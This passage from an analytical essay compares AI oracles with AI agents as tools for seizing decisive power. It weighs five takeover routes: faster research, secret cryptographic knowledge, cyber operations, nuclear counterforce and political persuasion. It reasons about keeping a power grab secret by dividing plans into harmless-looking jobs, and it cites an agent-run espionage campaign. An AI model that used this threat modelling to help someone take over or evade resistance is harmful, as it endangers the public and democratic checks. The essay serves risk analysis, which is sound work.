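If ten people know the secret, the chance of keeping it is about 90 per cent, but with 500 it is less than 1 per cent. The operator therefore has a strong reason to tell workers as little as possible, and an oracle can help by dividing the plan into jobs that look harmless. But somebody has to pass the instructions on. If 10,000 workers each need one new instruction a day, and a person takes five minutes to read and forward each answer, forwarding takes 833 hours a day, which is full-time work for 104 people. Each of them sees about 96 pieces of the plan a day. If they all work out what the plan is for, the chance of keeping the secret falls to about 35 per cent.

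An operator with agents can leave the forwarding to software. If only six people then know the plan, the chance of keeping it secret is about 94 per cent. The oracle's operator could also automate the forwarding with a query loop, but that would create an agent that acts by sending messages to staff. The need for cooperation therefore limits an operator with an oracle more than one with agents, even if both employ the same number of welders.

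However, governments and large companies already have people who pass on instructions. A president with an oracle doesn't need to recruit 104 coordinators, because the ministries and the army have thousands of them, and most are used to carrying out orders without hearing the reasons. For example, most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build a bomb until the United States had used one. The few who did know were a bigger risk, and one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the design to the Soviet Union.

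This reply is convincing for the long preparation that most plans would need, such as building factories or designing weapons. It is weaker for the moment when the operator openly takes power, because everyone can then see what the orders are for. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB tried to take over the country. They nominally commanded millions of armed people, but officers of an elite KGB unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Better advice might have helped the plotters choose a more willing unit, but with armed robots they wouldn't have needed to find one.

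People also follow a machine's instructions without anyone commanding them. As *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out, countless drivers who only want to get home follow the routes that Google Maps and Waze suggest, and together they change a city's traffic, sometimes for the worse. Other people carry out a machine's requests for pay. The worker who solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4 didn't know he was helping an AI, while the scientists in OpenAI's experiment knowingly carried out dozens of a model's proposals as part of their jobs. None of these people had to give up anything they cared about, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how many would knowingly help someone seize power. But it suggests that an operator could get a lot of ordinary work done without having to explain it.

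However, workers who are kept ignorant of a plan's purpose can't catch some of its mistakes. An Air Force officer can notice that a plan uses the wrong sensor for the weather because she knows what the plan is meant to achieve. A worker who receives one harmless-looking piece of a secret plan lacks that knowledge, so the operator has to find such mistakes personally or learn about them when something fails.

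## Which routes to decisive advantage depend on speed?

People carry out an oracle's answers slowly, but this matters much more for some ways of gaining power than for others. Delay can make a missile interceptor miss its target, while a slow research programme still makes the same discoveries later. Discussions of AI takeover usually involve one or more of five routes: faster research, secret knowledge, cyber operations, military force and persuasion. On each route, an operator needs to know how soon they must react to events and whether an opponent will also be reacting.

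### Faster research

An operator who wants Karnofsky's superweapons, or a better oracle, has to do research first. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models direct research when another model does the work. It used eight open-ended problems in AI development, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, described an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, wrote and ran the program, then reported the results without drawing conclusions. The Researcher read the report and described another experiment, and the two repeated this until the experiments had used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours had passed.

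The Researcher couldn't run experiments itself, so it was close to an oracle whose operator tries whatever it suggests. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same Coder, with at least two working on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem, with a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its runs cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

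Jaffe and Sherburn also let an older model, Opus 4.8, do both jobs. It was 0.80 times as efficient as the best experts when it ran its own experiments, and 0.84 times when it could only describe them to the Coder. The test was too small to rule out a 30 per cent loss of efficiency from splitting the jobs, but there was no sign that a model needs to run experiments itself to choose them well.

However, the Coder was itself a fast agent. Suppose a project takes 20 experiments when an expert chooses them, and each needs two hours of computing. A coding agent prepares an experiment in 20 minutes and a person in eight hours. A model that is 2.3 times as efficient needs only about nine experiments, or 8.7 on average. Ignoring nights and weekends, the project takes this long:

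| Who chooses the experiments | Who writes the code | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Person | 200 |
| Model | Person | 87 |
| Expert | Coding agent | 47 |
| Model | Coding agent | 20 |

When people write the code, the project still gets the full benefit of better choices and shrinks from 200 hours to 87. But a rival with ordinary experts and a coding agent finishes in 47 hours. The oracle's operator can get most of the time savings of a coding agent by asking the oracle to write the code too. If a person only has to run that code and send back the error messages, which might take an hour per experiment, the total falls to about 26 hours.

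Longer experiments also reduce the disadvantage of using a human operator. If each experiment needs 200 hours of computing, the model takes about 1,740 hours with a coding agent and 1,810 with a person who writes everything by hand, a difference of 4 per cent. The expert with a coding agent takes about 4,000 hours. Training a leading AI model takes weeks or months, so a slow operator matters less in the largest experiments than in the small ones that Jaffe and Sherburn used.

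Their problems were also unusually easy to score. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. They also supplied the problems, whereas a real researcher has to find them. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which of two safety proposals was better 60 per cent of the time, while the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was 77 per cent. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar result in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. For now, an oracle's operator may have to come up with the questions, though the answers will be excellent.

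Evidence from a working lab is harder to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, examined Anthropic from the inside, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concludes that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is 1.74).

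This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance of arriving by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

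The 1.7 figure doesn't separate what AI contributes by advising from what it contributes by acting, so we can only roughly estimate limits on how much of it would remain if people ran every step. In August the AI Futures Project cited estimates that AI makes coding between 1.04 and 4 times as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher, has considered the case in which everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck, so that Amdahl's law applies. If researchers spend half their time coding, then making coding 4 times as fast makes them 1.6 times as productive, while making it 1.04 times as fast makes them only 1.02 times as productive.

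So an operator who gave up coding agents might lose most of the gain or hardly any of it, but would probably keep some either way. Lifland and colleagues stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because a lab also needs computing power for its experiments. If faster coding can't explain the whole speed-up, some of the rest may come from better choices of experiment, which the operator would keep without coding agents.

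A speed-up of 1.7 is also much smaller than the one in the earlier race between an oracle and agents. A lab at that pace gains only 0.7 months of work each month on a lab with no AI, so it would need about 17 months to make up a year's deficit. But the gap could widen quickly if each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of when that happens. If AI directs all the experiments and the lab spends nothing on human researchers, progress sustains itself for most of the plausible range of one uncertain quantity, the return on better researchers. If a third of the spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, but they suggest that an operator who keeps people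 at every step would still get faster research, yet might miss the runaway growth that could turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one.

The laws of nature stay the same however long a researcher takes, so no single experiment requires a quick reaction. Rivals do respond, but they take weeks or months to hire, copy or steal. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces researchers, and perhaps the model itself. An operator who took a year to use a discovery might find that someone else already had it.

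### Secret knowledge

Some answers are valuable before anyone builds anything with them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. They said the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected, and that there is no immediate threat to the public.

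An oracle could supply knowledge like this, since a mathematical result is only text. But a weakness on paper may be impractical to exploit on real systems. The holder would also need access to messages worth reading, people to pick out the important ones from millions of others, and a way to act on them without revealing the source. Intelligence agencies already employ people who do all of this, but a private operator would have to recruit them.

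Very little of that work is urgent. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a National Security Agency warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Nobody can protect a message that an adversary has already stored, so the adversary can take as long as they like to read it, although most secrets lose value with age.

The opponent reacts by switching to stronger cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. According to Matishak and Martin, US agencies have until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, though the National Security Agency has urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up immediately. Somebody with a one-day cycle would have about 140 working days even in the shortest of these periods.

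Britain's reading of the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War shows how fast codebreakers may have to work. German operators changed their settings every day, so the British had to find the new ones just as often, and a week-old U-boat position was of little use. They managed this with about 9,000 people at Bletchley Park and machines they had designed in advance. They sometimes sent a spotter plane over a convoy they already knew about, so that the enemy would think the plane had found it. In February 1942 the German navy, unaware that anyone was reading its traffic, added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' machines, and the British could read almost none of the U-boats' messages until December.

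People could keep up with a daily cycle in 1942, and an operator with an oracle could do so now. Keeping the advantage is harder. Two companies separately found weaknesses within the same few months. They haven't revealed whether these were the same weaknesses, but a third lab could presumably find some too. Knowing a secret of this kind also isn't enough to defeat an opponent. The Allies still needed ships, aircraft and armies to use what they had read.

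### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of an AI acting faster than people can. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code agent for espionage. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to SecureWorld's news summary, *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic's full account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes thousands of requests, often several a second, with people making only four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

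People acting on an oracle's answers could not have matched that rate. But suppose a campaign takes 5,000 requests. One operator making 95 a day would need 53 working days, while 53 trained operators would need one, if the work divided neatly among them. A government could find that many, so the agent's speed may mainly have saved the group labour, which matters more to a small group than to a state.

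Whether speed also helped the group outpace its victims depends on how quickly victims respond. The security firm Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in its 2024 cases went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. An operator who needs a day between steps could take about 11 steps in that time, which might be enough to steal something but probably not to take control of a large organisation. If the defender's AI notices and shuts out an intruder within seconds, the operator can take only one step.

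A program written in advance can spread at full speed without any advice, but like any fixed rule, it can't adapt to changes its makers didn't plan for. In May 2017 the WannaCry program spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Within hours, a British researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. An agent might have noticed the change and responded. WannaCry's makers had to release a new version, and by then many organisations were repairing their systems.

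Cyber operations could support one of the other routes by spying on rivals or delaying their research. Cyber operations alone would give someone a decisive advantage only if the attacker kept control of a great many systems while thousands of defenders tried to remove the attacker's access. The attacker would face continual surprises, and an attacker who sends each one to an oracle by hand would lose to defenders who use agents.

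### Military force

Anyone who tried to dominate the world today would face rivals with nuclear weapons, which the United States did not in 1945. Deterrence works as long as each nuclear state expects some of its weapons to survive a surprise attack and reach the attacker. An AI could undermine deterrence by helping the attacker find hidden weapons before they are launched and intercept any that are launched.

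Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy even without advanced AI. By their calculations, the chance that an American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened missile silo had risen from 9 per cent in 1985 to 80 per cent in 2017. Better sensors were also making mobile missiles and submarines harder to hide. An AI that could combine all the data from those sensors would continue the trend.

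In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will improve tracking enough to make a disarming nuclear strike possible. An attacker has to find nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once, while the defender can respond with decoys, jamming, better protection or more weapons. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that AI can also help the side that is hiding, by producing convincing false signals.

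Even a very accurate first strike could fail to disarm a country with many weapons. Suppose a country has 200 weapons that could survive a first strike, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent it is about 82 per cent, leaving nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one survives. A single system that blinded every sensor and cut every line of command would change this calculation, because the failures would no longer be independent. But the attacker couldn't test such a system on the real opponent beforehand.

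The plan would take years to prepare and minutes to carry out. An oracle could help design the sensors and interceptors, and it would make no difference if an engineer took a day to read each answer, because the country would still have to build and launch them. During the attack, a day would be far too long, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. In that time, a mobile launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel 30 kilometres, so a person or machine would have to track it until the missile arrived.

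Controllers could do most of this, as they do in existing missile defences. The defender also has no time to invent anything during a half-hour battle, so the attacker's software would need to work out a new response only if the defender had already prepared something the software's designers hadn't foreseen. With many years to prepare and survival at stake, the defender would very probably have done so. A reasoning agent might recover from some of those surprises, but it would have only one attempt and a few minutes to understand each of them.

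The responses a rival can make over years are a bigger obstacle for both oracles and agents. A rival that sees a vast defence programme under way can build more missiles or adopt a policy of launching as soon as it detects an attack. It might also act before the programme is finished. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed close to giving that rival a monopoly on power. An oracle's operator would face these responses too, and a slower programme gives everyone more time to notice it.

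In a long conventional war, both sides can learn as they fight. In Ukraine, Russian and Ukrainian drone units have repeatedly changed their radio links and software over periods of weeks to get round each other's jamming. Someone with an oracle and good factories could keep up with that pace, but not with an opponent whose AI agents rewrote its drones' software every hour.

### Persuasion and politics

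Quick replies help with persuasion, since a good canvasser listens and adjusts, but a written message can also change people's views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation changed people's views 41 to 52 per cent more than a short written message from the same model. The written message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, though it couldn't respond to the reader.

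Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a percentage point. Filling the conversation with factual claims helped most, although the more persuasive models also made more false claims. Both results help an operator who relies on people, because an oracle can write one set of arguments for everybody and volunteers can deliver it.

But the operator may not need volunteers for the conversations. A chatbot that only replies to messages is an oracle, even though the operator gains rather than the person asking. It can respond in seconds because it doesn't have to do anything except answer. A ban on agents would leave this route open, as long as people chose to talk to the chatbot.

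In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots shortly before elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

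Ten points would decide most elections, but a campaign would get much less. In the British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If one voter in ten had such a conversation, and four-tenths of a ten-point effect lasted until election day, the average shift would be

10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 points

Reaching people is the difficult part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods were much easier to expand. These experiments used models that are now more than a year old. A more persuasive model would raise the ten in the formula, but it wouldn't by itself raise the share of voters who agreed to talk, which was a tenth.

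A campaign that lasts for months seldom needs to act quickly on an oracle's advice. Its staff can study the polls once a week, ask the oracle what to change and have new material ready the next day. They need to be quicker after a debate or a scandal, when opponents and journalists may settle on a story within hours. Campaign teams have always managed that without an oracle, and one that answers in two seconds could only help them.

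The opponents would use AI too, and two campaigns with equally persuasive models would largely cancel each other out. Even a party that won every election in its own country would control only that country. To dominate the world, it would have to persuade foreign publics whose governments could block its chatbots, or use its own government's power on one of the other routes. Persuasion is the route where an oracle is at the smallest disadvantage to an agent, but it is probably also the least likely to be decisive by itself.

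### If organisations set the pace

All this assumes that the operator's delay is an important part of the total. In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) think that how quickly AI's effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

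If they are right, an oracle's disadvantage is small. Suppose a government needs four and a half years to retrain staff, change laws and build factories, and another six months for people to read and approve an oracle's answers. Using an agent that eliminated those six months would shorten the plan from five years to four and a half. A rival that started the same plan a year later with agents would still finish six months after the government.

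Agents would gain less than their supporters expect, for the same reason. An agent could design a weapon or draft a perfect law overnight, but it would still have to wait for a factory to build the weapon or a parliament to pass the law. Its owner could avoid the wait only by replacing organisations instead of changing them, for instance with a company that had no human staff. That company would have no old habits to unlearn, but it would still depend on suppliers, courts and customers with old habits of their own.

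The delay would also help everyone who wants to prevent a takeover. Rivals would have years to copy the leader's technology or form an alliance, so a decisive advantage would be harder to get with either an oracle or an agent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For example, a hospital that can restore its records in an hour would be much less vulnerable to a cyberattack, even one that takes only a second.

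Their argument is strongest for politics and military force, where an operator has to work through large institutions. It is weaker where a few people can act without changing the institutions around them. The spies who used Claude Code didn't need to reform any institution first, and a small group could read a rival's old messages in private. The estimated doubling of progress at Anthropic suggests that a single willing organisation can also change quickly. An operator seeking a decisive advantage would have good reason to prefer routes like these, and would want an agent for the cyber route.

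The answers for the five routes are:

| Route | How fast must the operator react? | Does an opponent react too? | Could an oracle with willing people do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster research | Days or weeks, and longer for large experiments | Yes, over months, by copying, stealing or doing its own research | Yes, against slower rivals, but people at every step may prevent runaway growth |
| Secret knowledge | About a day for fresh messages, with no limit for stored ones | Yes, over months or years, by switching to stronger cryptography | Yes, but the knowledge is decisive only if it supports another route |
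| Cyber operations | Days against people, seconds against automated defences | Yes, continually | For spying on slow defenders, yes; for keeping control against agents, probably not |
| Military force | Years for design and building, seconds or minutes in use | Yes, over years beforehand, and during the fighting | The design, yes; the fighting only if controllers can handle the opponent's surprises |
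| Persuasion and politics | Seconds in a conversation, days or weeks in a campaign | Yes, within hours or days | Yes, but it would be unlikely to win more than one country |
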